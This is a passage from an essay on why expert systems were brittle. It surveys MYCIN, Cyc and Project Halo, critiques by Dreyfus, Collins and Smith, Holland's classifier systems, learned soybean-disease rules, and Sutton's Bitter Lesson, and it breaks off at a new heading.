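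McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, described what happens if someone tells MYCIN that a patient has the cholera bacterium in the intestines. MYCIN recommends only two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera drains the body of fluid, and the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's knowledge base covers bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It has no concept of illness or death, so it cannot represent the fact that a patient must live long enough for a drug to work.

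The cholera example is not clear-cut. Cholera lay outside the blood infections and meningitis that MYCIN's builders had in mind, and physicians learn in training that cholera patients need fluids. One more special rule would have fixed the case without any common sense. But that rule would not help with other diseases that kill faster than their cures work, whereas the general knowledge that a patient must stay alive long enough to be cured applies to all of them. This is probably the best argument for the common-sense view. Builders have to think of exceptions one at a time, and every new expert system needs its own, but they would have to write down general knowledge only once.

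McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood its limits. A physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. McCarthy was less confident about how to give a program that common sense. In the cholera case, the drug kills bacteria while the patient loses fluid, and he knew of no convenient formal notation for what people know about simultaneous events. Lenat thought AI researchers already understood enough about representation to start, but that nobody had done the work.

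### A rule about interviews

Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, blamed a lack of general knowledge for both brittleness and the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Their idea of general knowledge included the facts in an encyclopedia, the common sense its writers assume readers have (an object can't be in two places at once), and everything a person knows about unrelated fields, which can help by analogy. For example, a doctor who is stuck might think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it.

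Their main example is a rule that an expert might type into an ordinary expert-system shell: if the doctor asks the patient "do you have x?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has x. The rule looks sensible to people because they know what doctors, patients and interviews are. To the inference engine the terms are arbitrary labels, and the rule would work the same way if they were F083 and F002. Eventually the rule leads to a wrong diagnosis, and the builder adds an exception for things that patients lie about. Somebody then has to list those things and revise the list as new diseases appear and people become embarrassed about different things.

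With Cyc, the expert would first have to place the interview question among the concepts already in the knowledge base. It is a kind of querying, which is a kind of two-way communicating, which is a kind of communicating. The general concepts carry conditions for success. In communicating, for instance, the recipient must be able to understand the message and the speaker must want to convey it, and remembering has to be accurate. When someone requests all the ways in which the interview question can fail, the program finds nothing stored under that question. It therefore collects the steps and conditions from the more general concepts and negates each condition. The output is a list of six exceptions:

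- the patient didn't understand the question
- the doctor didn't really want to ask it
- the doctor misunderstood the reply
- the patient didn't want to give the true answer
- the patient misremembered the answer
- the doctor misremembered what the answer meant

Nobody wrote these conditions for medicine, and they would also apply to a police interview or a job application. The example shows very well how general knowledge could reduce brittleness, but it is weaker evidence that it would. A list of things that can go wrong does not show which of them has gone wrong with this patient, and the list has no natural end. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that going one level deeper would always produce more exceptions, though increasingly unlikely ones, such as a deaf patient whose silence the doctor takes for "I don't know".

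The papyrus in the dark hallway is a similar case. A program with enough general knowledge about plants could work out that wet soil suits a papyrus and that yellow leaves may mean too little light, and could then display a question about where the pot stands. The bridesmaid's case is harder, because general knowledge about weddings would not have changed ONCOCIN's recommendation unless somebody had entered that there was a wedding the next day. Van der Lei's internist had the same trouble with the patients' records.

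To ease the bottleneck, Lenat and his colleagues proposed entering new knowledge by copying a similar entry and editing it. An expert who needed the concept of a patient could copy the entry for students, since both are people who receive a service, and change what differed. Close matches would become more common as the knowledge base grew. The program was supposed to automate part of this work by analogy. For example, it might already have a mapping between medicine and warfare, in which bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. If it then found a military rule about infiltrators who weaken the enemy from within, with no medical counterpart, it could propose creating one and make most of the substitutions itself. Lenat and his colleagues conceded in their 1985 article that these ideas about analogy might not scale up, and later descriptions of Cyc cover general knowledge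 far more than analogy.

### How Cyc works

Cyc at first stored its knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots such as "colour: grey". Many ordinary statements were awkward to express in frames. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gave as examples a three-way relation (Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio) and a statement about what one country believes another country wants. By the late 1980s the team had moved to CycL, a logical language that can express such statements and statements about other statements.

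Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through a small case. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. One of the assertions that Cyc would need is that people love their children:

(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

Here ∀ stands for "for every", ∧ for "and", and ⇒ for "implies", so the formula covers every pair of a parent x and a child y. Other assertions state that a daughter is a child of her parents, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that anyone who sees an event knows who did what, that an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. The engine provisionally assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this with the assertions two at a time. After about half a dozen steps it reaches a contradiction,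 so it concludes that the person is smiling. These steps also serve as the explanation.

Each step is logically valid, but premises such as "people love their children" are true only by default, that is, unless something shows otherwise. The risk that some premise fails grows with the length of the chain, and Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held independently in 99% of cases, all hundred would hold only about 37% of the time. The real figure should be higher, since many steps are presumably definitions with no exceptions. Cyc also looks for arguments on the other side and compares them.

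Unlike MYCIN, Cyc does not attach a number, called a certainty factor, to each uncertain statement. Lenat thought these numbers became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc's builders could instead add a statement that one assertion is less likely than another.

Each assertion in Cyc belongs to one or more contexts, which the builders call microtheories, and assertions in different contexts can disagree without producing a contradiction. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts. This is false during heart surgery, and in total darkness you cannot see noses either. Each context therefore has its own background assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that the people present are more or less healthy. When an editor enters something that conflicts with existing knowledge, a software tool points out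 the conflict, and the editor works out which context each assertion belongs to. But by 2010 Cyc had more than 20,000 contexts, and even a trained editor could take several minutes to choose the right one for a new assertion.

The other difficulty is speed. A general method for drawing every conclusion from statements in so rich a language is far too slow. Cyc therefore stores many assertions in several forms and uses special-purpose reasoners, each fast on one kind of problem. There were 20 of these in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One balances chemical equations. Another handles transitive relations, such as location. To answer whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general theorem prover would have to work through a long chain of places within places, but this reasoner has stored all the results beforehand and looks up the answer in one step.

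The team kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until they noticed that more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. They switched it off in about 2013. According to Lenat and Marcus, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Without the prover, however, Cyc can fail to derive a conclusion that follows from its knowledge base because nobody has written a reasoner that can derive it.

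When Cyc is too slow on a new application, the team shows human experts its long chain of reasoning, asks how they avoid it, and writes a new reasoner based on their answers. This would have worried Musen, because it relies on experts' insight into their own methods, which the stockbrokers and the medical teacher turned out to lack. But the team can quickly check whether the new reasoner solves the problem faster, even if the expert described the method inaccurately.

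### Ten thousand links and one rule

General rules can save an enormous amount of writing. Suppose that someone wants Cyc to work out that Bullwinkle, a cartoon moose, and Mickey Mouse are not the same individual. A list of all pairs of individuals who differ would need more than 10²⁰ entries, by Lenat and Marcus's estimate. It would be better to state that no moose is a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair of kinds. With 10,000 kinds of living things, the number of pairs is

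10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000.

(Lenat and Marcus put the number at about a hundred million, which counts each pair in both orders.) A person working full time and typing one statement a minute would need more than 400 years to type fifty million statements.

Cyc's builders instead used the biologists' classification, which links each kind to the next larger group. Moose are linked to the deer family, and the deer family to a larger group of hoofed mammals. This takes roughly 10,000 statements. They then added a single rule: for any two groups, if no chain of links leads from either one up to the other, assume that nothing belongs to both. The engine finds no chain from moose up to mouse or from mouse up to moose, so it concludes that no individual is both and that Bullwinkle and Mickey are different. A chain does lead from moose up to deer, so the rule does not apply to that pair.

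The rule treats a missing chain as proof that there is none, a limited form of the closed-world assumption. Papyrus is a sedge, but if nobody has entered that link, the engine will infer that no papyrus is a sedge, with the same certainty as it infers that no moose is a mouse.

The saving also depends on the subject. Biologists had already arranged living things so that any two groups are either nested or separate, but most everyday categories overlap without one containing the other. Papyrus, for example, is both a marsh plant and a houseplant. Lenat described a similar rule for Cyc's thousand or so occupations, which spared the builders about a million statements such as "doctors are rarely plumbers". The conclusion has to be "rarely" because one person can have two occupations.

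### The forecasts and the outcome

Under the 1985 plan, a small team would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume encyclopedia, each of a different type, along with the common sense needed to understand them. Between 1988 and 1993, a staff of 10 to 50 would add the other 30,000 or so by copying and editing, at about a paragraph per person per day, for a total of 150 person-years. Lenat and colleagues reported that each article at that point required dozens of new common-sense concepts. They guessed that after the first few thousand articles, this would fall to about one new concept for every ten articles, and wrote that if the number did not fall, that would be an interesting finding about common sense.

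The team soon changed its target from what articles state to what their writers leave out, so editors searched ordinary text for places where a writer relies on the reader's knowledge. In "the horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were "roof". An editor who notices this can record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then generalise as far as the statement remains true by default. For example, "different horses don't share a leg" becomes "different physical objects don't share physical parts", which is a good default even though semi-detached houses share a wall.

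| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Most of a desk encyclopedia encoded in about ten years; commercial products in the mid to late 1990s | The team turned to unstated knowledge and rewrote Cyc in a new language |
| 1990 | On schedule for Cyc to begin learning largely by reading in about 1995 | Editors were still writing assertions by hand in 1995, and long afterwards |
| 1995 | High hopes for language understanding and machine learning, built on Cyc, within ten years | Both fields advanced, mostly without Cyc |
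| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with help from the public | About 24.5 million by 2017 |

The amount of knowledge that Cyc supposedly needed before it could learn for itself also kept growing. Lenat, who died in 2023, recalled in 1995 that the founders had aimed for a critical mass of a million hand-written axioms, and reported that they had about that many after a person-century of work. But in 1991 he had put the break-even point at about ten million, and by 2001 he was giving 100 million as roughly what a typical person knows. Thirty-one years after the project started, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the people behind Cyc considered it ready for use.

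In *Cyc*, a 2025 obituary for the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over four decades, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. These figures are a little hard to reconcile with Lenat's estimate that one rule took about 80 minutes, including testing. At 2,000 hours a year, 2,000 person-years is 4 million hours, or about 8 minutes per rule. Later rules must have been much quicker to enter than early ones. Perhaps a large knowledge base is easier to add to, as Lenat had predicted, or perhaps the later rules were simpler. Lenat and Marcus report that Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, tried larger teams and generally found that total output fell.

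Outsiders could not examine the system, so it is difficult to say more. Cycorp released a small part of the knowledge base as OpenCyc in 2001 and withdrew it in 2017. A larger version for researchers disappeared about two years later, and by then much of the documentation had gone from the web. The full system was never tested on a public benchmark, so outsiders don't know how often its answers were right, how it handled cases its builders had not foreseen, or how much its common sense contributed to the commercial work. From outside, that work looks like ordinary database integration and expert systems. Even Wolfram (2023), who also built large knowledge systems, mentions in his warm tribute, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, that he never managed to use Cyc.

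The missed forecasts are strong evidence against the idea that hand-written knowledge would at some point start to grow by itself. They are much weaker evidence against the diagnosis that programs were brittle because they lacked common sense, since that diagnosis could be right even if writing common sense down in logic is a bad way to supply it.

### Project Halo

The closest thing to an outside test was Project Halo, whose results were published in 2004. It was funded by Vulcan, a company owned by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, which hoped eventually to build a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer questions across the sciences and explain its answers. For a pilot study, Vulcan hired three teams to encode 70 pages of a first-year college chemistry textbook. The teams came from Cycorp, a company called Ontoprise, and the research institute SRI International, which had help from Boeing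 and the University of Texas. SRI already had a library of general concepts and Cycorp had Cyc, while Ontoprise started from scratch.

The teams had four months and 50 sample questions. Vulcan then locked the finished systems away on its own computers and released 100 new questions in the style of the Advanced Placement exam, which American school students take for college credit. Each team spent two weeks translating the questions into its own formal language, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor lost information. Three chemistry professors marked 168 separate answers, once for correctness and once for the quality of the explanation.

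All three systems scored above 40% for correctness with most graders. Vulcan considered this comparable to a 3 on the exam's five-point scale, on which students average 2.82. SRI finished slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which finished slightly ahead of Cycorp. The teams had not seen the questions beforehand, so the result is respectable evidence that a hand-built knowledge base can handle new problems in a well-defined field.

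The exam results are awkward for Lenat. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the other teams', but Cycorp could not show that the extra knowledge had helped. The organisers had included 25 questions that went somewhat beyond the syllabus, partly to see whether the systems with general knowledge would do better on them. A few needed some everyday knowledge. SRI did clearly best on the 25 questions, and the organisers were surprised that Cycorp did not do better. The extra knowledge also took time to search. After each team had improved its system, Ontoprise's took 9 minutes to complete the exam, SRI's took 30 minutes and Cycorp's took 27 hours.

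This result is limited evidence for several reasons. Cycorp used only a fraction of Cyc's existing concepts, about 14,000. It lost marks on multiple-choice questions because its system sometimes returned more than one letter. Textbook chemistry also needs little common sense. Cyc's builders expected common sense to matter most in interpreting English, but the systems did not have to do that because people translated the questions. SRI also had four chemists, who condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws before the engineers encoded it. The other teams relied on knowledge engineers and later said they would use chemists if they did it again.

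The teams looked for the cause of every lost mark. The most common problem with the knowledge itself was poor modelling, where an engineer had encoded something incorrectly, missed an assumption that chemists make, or chosen the wrong level of abstraction. Musen and van der Lei would have expected this. Explanations were another weakness, especially for Cycorp, whose system sometimes produced more than 16 pages for one answer, with trivial steps obscuring the chemistry.

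One question on which all three systems failed dramatically concerned phenol, a very weak acid, in a very dilute solution. The usual shortcut takes the concentration of hydrogen ions as the square root of the acid's equilibrium constant times its concentration:

√(1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸,

which corresponds to a pH of about 7.4. But a pH above 7 would make the solution alkaline, and the question asked for an explanation of the unreasonable value. The shortcut ignores the hydrogen ions that water itself supplies, and at this dilution they outnumber those from the acid. Including them gives a pH just below 7. Like the first houseplant rule, the shortcut carries no warning of where it stops working. A student can catch the error by remembering that adding acid does not make water alkaline, which is just the sort of more general knowledge that Lenat wanted programs to fall back on.

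Vulcan estimated the cost at about $10,000 a page, or $700,000 for each team, and said it would have to fall a lot. The next phase of Halo therefore aimed at tools that would let scientists enter knowledge with little help from engineers, the same goal Musen had pursued with OPAL.

### Common sense after language models

Cyc kept some defenders outside the company. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, took Lenat's side in a 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The fullest defence came just before Lenat's death, when he and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, including giving the source of every piece of knowledge behind an answer, revising earlier conclusions when new information arrives, and having an accurate picture of what it does and doesn't know. They argued that language models, neural networks trained to predict and produce text, struggled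 with most of these. ChatGPT had stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, but when they asked whether Romeo dies during it, ChatGPT answered that there was no way to know. They wanted to combine language models with Cyc's logical reasoning, treating a model's statement as suspect if no logical argument supported it, and a logical conclusion as suspect if nothing like it appeared anywhere in human writing.

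Their examples of bad answers come from 2023 chatbots and are poor evidence about later models. Their point about sources has held up better. Cyc can list every assertion behind a conclusion, and a person can inspect and correct each one, whereas a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer.

Language models also count against one of Lenat's central assumptions, that there was no way to avoid encoding the world's knowledge by hand. The 1985 article made this claim and described an encyclopedia's raw text as of little use, although other projects later collected common sense as plain English sentences. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics could not settle what "they" refers to in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Language models now routinely settle such questions, using what they learned from text. This supports the belief that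 a program needs broad knowledge of everyday life to cope with unexpected questions, but it also shows that nobody has to write that knowledge in logic first.

Marcus argued in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023* that someone still has to get machines to represent and reason about common sense, though he did not expect Cyc to replace language models. Others who agree have looked for a way to do this without Cyc. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) takes up the list of 16 abilities, but describes Cyc as proprietary and complex, and suggests that its reception elsewhere may have been lukewarm because it is closed.

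Vinay Chaudhri, who had worked on SRI's Project Halo team, and many colleagues proposed an open successor to Cyc in *A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025). The paper grew out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers. It argues that AI still lacks a general store of knowledge that anyone can use and verify, and that this limits language models, robots and fact-checkers. Many contributors would build separate modules under shared conventions and try them out in practical applications, instead of one company writing one enormous knowledge base. Outsiders could test the result, which would fix the most frustrating thing about Cyc. It is less certain whether contributors could agree on conventions, since Protégé's users had little success exchanging knowledge bases and Cycorp struggled to keep even its own staff consistent.

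### Smith's objection

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith doubted that the plan could work even with unlimited time and money. His 1991 essay *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* replied to *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum had argued that intelligence depends above all on a very large amount of explicit knowledge. Smith complained that they went straight from this sweeping hypothesis to the details of entering facts, skipping the questions that a theory of intelligence has to answer, such as what makes a symbol mean anything and whether all of a person's knowledge takes the form of separate statements.

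Smith argued that meaning depends on circumstances and use. "It is four o'clock" is true or false depending on when someone says it, and knowing the time is useful mainly to someone who can catch a train. An encyclopedia's sentences have meaning because readers connect them with the world, not because the encyclopedia understands them. Smith thought the same would hold for an electronic encyclopedia that could also draw inferences. Adding more sentences would not change this, because the connection with the world does not consist of sentences.

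Cyc's later design answers part of the objection. Its contexts can represent a single moment in a conversation, in which "now" and "he" have definite meanings, and with 1,100 reasoners it no longer relies on a single form of representation. But somebody or something still has to recognise which context the program is in. In the cholera case, the physician does this by looking at the patient, while MYCIN has only what the physician types.

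Smith's objection is hard to test because it concerns what understanding is, and an electronic encyclopedia could give readers useful, reliable warnings about cholera without understanding them. The objection bears on brittleness mainly through its claim that competent people rely on a practical engagement with their surroundings that no list of statements captures. If that is right, a larger knowledge base will keep failing in situations that people handle without thinking of any facts.

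## Dreyfus, Holland and others: skill has to be learned, not written down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had criticized AI since the 1960s on grounds close to Smith's. In the 1980s he and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed this criticism into an account of how people become experts, which gave a specific reason to expect rule-based programs to fall short of expert skill. The computer scientist John Holland accepted rules but thought programs were brittle because people had to write them. He expected a program that could make and test its own rules to cope better with surprises.

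### Rules for beginners

In *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1992) illustrate their five stages of skill with chess. A beginner follows strict rules about features anyone can recognise without understanding the position, such as how much material each side has. A more experienced player notices things that only make sense in context, such as a weakness on the king's side. After much more play, a master looks at the board for a few seconds and concludes that the issue is whether to attack or defend on the king's side. For the expert, the right move simply comes to mind. Experts can still recall and follow the old rules, but doing so makes their play as halting as it was when they were learning.

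Musen relied on a similar theory of stages, but he thought that an engineer and an expert could still invent a model that works. The Dreyfuses were more pessimistic because they believed that experience changes the connections between an expert's neurons in ways that nobody can describe in terms of concepts, goals or rules. If so, an interview mostly yields the rules that the expert learned as a student, and an expert system that uses them will perform at a beginner's level, though very quickly.

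The Dreyfuses admit that they cannot prove this. Their evidence is that experts respond almost instantly and without effort, that experts are rarely aware of consulting a theory of their field, and that even the most complex expert systems had not reached true expert level wherever anyone could check. The speed and lack of awareness show that experts don't consciously apply rules, but they might still do so unconsciously. The claim about expert systems seems to conflict with MYCIN's results on meningitis. The Dreyfuses could answer that the Stanford specialists in that test worked only from written summaries. They hold that people can't reliably say what they would do in a described situation, at least in everyday skills such as conversation or hammering a nail. But specialists often advise colleagues by telephone, so judging a patient from a description is part of their ordinary work.

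The psychologist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had suggested that experts match each new situation against tens of thousands of remembered ones. The Dreyfuses rejected this too, partly because someone would have to say what counts as similar. For example, a papyrus is like a rubber plant in that both are kept as potted houseplants, but like a water lily in that both root in water.

The Dreyfuses were more hopeful about neural networks, which learn from examples and don't need a written theory of the field, but they doubted that networks would generalise as people do. A network has so many adjustable connections that even tens of thousands of training cases do not determine their values, so two networks can agree on every training case and disagree completely on new ones. The Dreyfuses retell what they call a legend, in which the army trained a network to spot tanks among trees. The network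 did well until it was tested on new photographs. It had learned to detect shadows, because the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one.

Human experts mostly agree with one another, although each has learned from different cases. The Dreyfuses thought this was because future experts are taught the same textbook rules, which shape how later experience changes the brain even after the experts stop using them. They thought a network should likewise begin with concepts and only then learn from cases, but nobody knew how to build one that could. The Dreyfuses thought networks might become expert in isolated fields such as chess, but saw little reason for optimism about general intelligence in the coming century. In the meantime, they wanted computers to give human experts facts and displays that would improve their intuition. This avoids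 brittle advice by leaving the judgement to a person.

### What users and builders leave unsaid

In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. Every successful group had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Collins concluded that some knowledge passes only through personal contact, which would make it hard to put into a knowledge base.

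In his 1990 book *Artificial Experts*, Collins argues that expert systems work because users supply what the systems lack without noticing. Even a pocket calculator depends on this. To convert a height of 5 feet 9 inches to centimetres, the user has to turn it into 69 inches and multiply by 2.54. The display shows 175.26, and the user reports 175, because nobody measures people to a tenth of a millimetre. People do this so easily that they credit the calculator with the whole job.

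If Collins is right, brittleness depends partly on who uses a program. MYCIN's advice on cholera was dangerous only if someone followed it without looking at the patient, and the advice about the papyrus would do no harm if the user were a gardener. The people who most need an expert system are the least able to make up for its gaps. Tests can also make a program look better than it is if people prepare its input, as Project Halo's engineers did when they spent two weeks translating the exam questions.

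The anthropologist Diana Forsythe began fieldwork in AI laboratories in 1986 and spent several years watching knowledge engineers, the people who built expert systems, at work. The engineers treated knowledge as what an expert could state in an interview, preferably as general rules. They gave little weight to what experts did without comment or picked up from colleagues, and they seldom watched experts work. Forsythe noticed a similar omission when the engineers described their own jobs. They mentioned solving problems and writing programs, but tended to leave out the meetings and computer maintenance that took up much of their time.

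Forsythe's findings suggest a more hopeful diagnosis than the Dreyfuses'. Some of the missing knowledge may not have been deeply tacit. Like the bridesmaid's wedding, it went unrecorded because nobody thought it counted, and engineers who spent more time on the wards might have caught it. But Forsythe worked in only a few laboratories and had no comparison group of systems whose builders had observed experts as she did, so her evidence can't show how much brittleness such observation would have prevented.

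### Holland's competing rules

Holland proposed an engineering approach in his 1986 chapter *Escaping Brittleness*. An expert system's rules stay the same until a person changes them, so the system can't adapt to an unexpected situation until a knowledge engineer revises them. Holland's alternative, the classifier system, also consists of if-then rules, but it revises them itself. In a book published the same year, Holland and others promised performance and learning without the brittleness "characteristic of most expert systems" (quoted in Bull's *Learning Classifier Systems*).

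A classifier system describes each situation as a string of ones and zeros. A houseplant adviser might use four digits, for yellow leaves, wet soil, dim light and flowers. The string 1110 stands for a plant with yellow leaves, wet soil and dim light but no flowers. The condition of a rule is a string of the same length that may also contain #, meaning "either". The rule "if 11##, withhold water" covers every plant with yellow leaves and wet soil.

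The system compares all its rules with the situation at once, and those that match compete by bidding. Each rule has a strength, a number that sums up how well it has done so far. A simple version of the bid is

bid = 0.1 × strength × share of digits specified.

Suppose two rules each have a strength of 100. "If 11##, withhold water" specifies half its digits and bids 5. "If 111#, move the plant to the light" specifies three quarters and bids 7.5. In a dim hallway both rules match, and the second usually wins because its bid is higher. In a bright room only the first matches. The general rule acts as a default and the specific one as its exception, so nobody has to add "unless the light is dim" to the general rule.

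The next problem is credit assignment, or working out which rules deserve credit for a good result. Only the last rule in a chain leads to an action, but the earlier ones made that action possible. In Holland's solution, the bucket brigade, only the last rule collects the reward, but each winning rule gives its bid to the rule whose conclusion it used, much as a shopkeeper pays a wholesaler.

In the chain of three houseplant rules that ends in "no water for two weeks", each rule starts with a strength of 100 and, for simplicity, bids a tenth of its strength. The reward is 50 whenever the plant recovers.

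| | Rule 1 (roots short of air) | Rule 3 (needs a dry spell) | Rule 5 (no water for two weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After one recovery | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After two | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| After three | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |

The credit moves back one rule with each success, and no part of the system needs a record of the whole chain. But this is slow, and in a chain of a hundred steps, such as Cyc often produces, the first rule would gain nothing until the hundredth success.

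The bucket brigade only ranks rules that already exist. To create new ones, Holland used a genetic algorithm, which picks strong rules as parents, cuts both at the same point and swaps the tails. Suppose it cuts "if 11##, withhold water" and "if #01#, move the plant to the light" after the second digit. One child is "if 111#, move the plant to the light", which is the rule the papyrus in the hallway needed. The other is "if #0##, withhold water", which would stop people from watering any plant in dry soil. The children replace weak rules, and the bucket brigade then ranks them with the rest.

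With this method, the bad child loses strength only after some plants have died. A hospital could not let a program learn on patients this way. The designer also had to decide that one of the digits would record the light. If the designer had left it out, recombination would not have found it. Musen and van der Lei had traced the same difficulty in pattern recognition.

Frey and Slate used Holland-style rules to sort 20,000 patterns, taken from distorted images of printed capitals, into the 26 letters. Their best version got a little over 80% right. On the same data, a program that copies the label of the most similar training example gets about 95%. Nobody had to write the rules, but rules of this kind were a rather poor way to store what the system had learned.

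### Soybean diseases

A better-known experiment directly compared written rules with learned ones. Michalski and Chilausky (1999), in a paper first published in 1980, complained that encoding experts' knowledge takes a lot of time and effort, and tried deriving the rules from examples instead. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues) describes the resulting system and gives the scores.

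Plant pathologists stated one set of rules, and a learning program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. Both sets used the same kind of description of a sick plant, made up of features such as the month, the rainfall and the type of leaf spot. The team chose the features, 41 in the finished system, so that a grower could report them without special equipment.

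The experts' rules could separate essential signs, worth 80% of the score, from confirming ones, worth 20%. For powdery mildew, the essential signs are that it is August or September, that the leaves are abnormal, and that mildew is growing on their upper surface. The confirming signs are below-normal rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal. A plant that shows everything except the low rainfall scores

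0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

The program gave the disease with the highest score as its first choice and listed any others that scored within 0.2 of it as alternatives. The results on 340 test cases were as follows.

| | Experts' rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those listed | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.64 |

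Pathologists had stated the rules and had also made the diagnoses that the program learned from, so they could evidently recognise the diseases better than they could explain how they did it. The Dreyfuses and Musen would both have predicted this. But the experts' rules nearly always included the right disease in the list of possible diagnoses. The pathologists seem to have known which signs mattered but to have been worse at saying how much each one mattered.

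The comparison was also somewhat uneven. The learning program fitted its rules to cases, but there is little sign that anyone revised the experts' rules that way. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on a note by Marion Edwards, who had found that an expert rule for a root disease required below-normal rainfall, although rainfall had been above normal in all ten cases of the disease in her data. Testing the rule on a few cases would have exposed the mistake, and changing one symbol would have fixed it.

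Edwards could not reproduce the published scores for the experts' rules. She used the public copy of the data, which differs from the original. It lists 144 plants as having normal stems but having fallen over, probably because someone swapped "yes" and "no". Another learning program later scored about 97% on the public data, so the result for learned rules is probably sound, but it is less certain how much worse the experts' rules did.

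The experiment is good evidence that learning can ease the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck when diagnosed cases are available. It provides little evidence about brittleness, because the test cases had the same diseases and features as the training cases. Neither set of rules could have named a disease that was new to Illinois, although a minimum score might have made the program withhold a diagnosis. Learning is also impossible until there are cases to learn from, whereas MYCIN's builders could add a new drug combination as soon as they read about it in a journal.

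### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn from reward, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power, including learning, have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Many chess researchers had tried to program an understanding of the game, but the machine that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, general methods also succeeded in Go, where programs combined search with learning from self-play. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced features that people had designed by hand.

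Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Built-in knowledge helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but it complicates a program in ways that make the program less able to use more computation later. He also thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them. He wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

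This is a strong record, and language models have since extended it. It supports the Dreyfuses only in part, because the machine that beat Kasparov had nothing like a master's intuition. A program can evidently match experts without acquiring skill as they do. Sutton's examples also favour learning and search, because a program can practise a game millions of times and the rules determine who has won. Medicine offered MYCIN's builders neither advantage in 1972, and they would have had to wait decades for cheaper computers. Feigenbaum's advice to put the effort into specialist knowledge may have been right for its time, even if Sutton is right about the long run. Sutton also compares methods by their overall performance, but a program can do very well on average and still fail without warning.

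### Hanson and Yudkowsky on typing knowledge in

Eliezer Yudkowsky opposed hand-entered knowledge for a different reason. *Artificial Addition* (Yudkowsky, 2007) imagines a world in which people can add but don't know how they do it. Their calculators rely on a giant table of facts, such as "seven plus six is thirteen", which experts have typed in for numbers up to a hundred, so entering 200 + 200 produces an error. Some researchers want to enter more facts. Others want a calculator that learns from sets of apples, reads the Web, has as much computing power as a brain, or runs on a neural network that nobody understands. None of them is looking for the missing insight, which is how addition works.

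The parable describes brittleness well, because any table, however long, is finite. But it assumes that common sense, like addition, has a compact method behind it. Lenat thought common sense was mostly a very large number of separate facts, and the parable doesn't show that he was wrong.

Robin Hanson defended Lenat in December 2008, after Yudkowsky described him as wasting his life on Cyc. Lenat had earlier written EURISKO, a program that devised new rules of thumb, and had concluded from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they contain so little knowledge. Hanson found this plausible, and expected that if knowledge mattered that much, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. He also thought programs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before programs able to read ordinary human writing.

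Yudkowsky replied that you can train a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is capital of" and "France", but you cannot explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its mind is vastly more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already do many things that chimpanzees can't. Another participant pointed out that a book of Go problems makes people better at Go, but nobody had managed to turn all the available knowledge of the game into a strong program. Symbols that help a human reader may be useless to a machine that cannot process them correctly.

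Hanson's forecast was wrong, since language models learned from ordinary writing and needed little from Cyc. Yudkowsky's parable also holds up poorly, since a language model is roughly a neural network that nobody fully understands, trained on the Web with a great deal of computing power.

### Language models and easy questions

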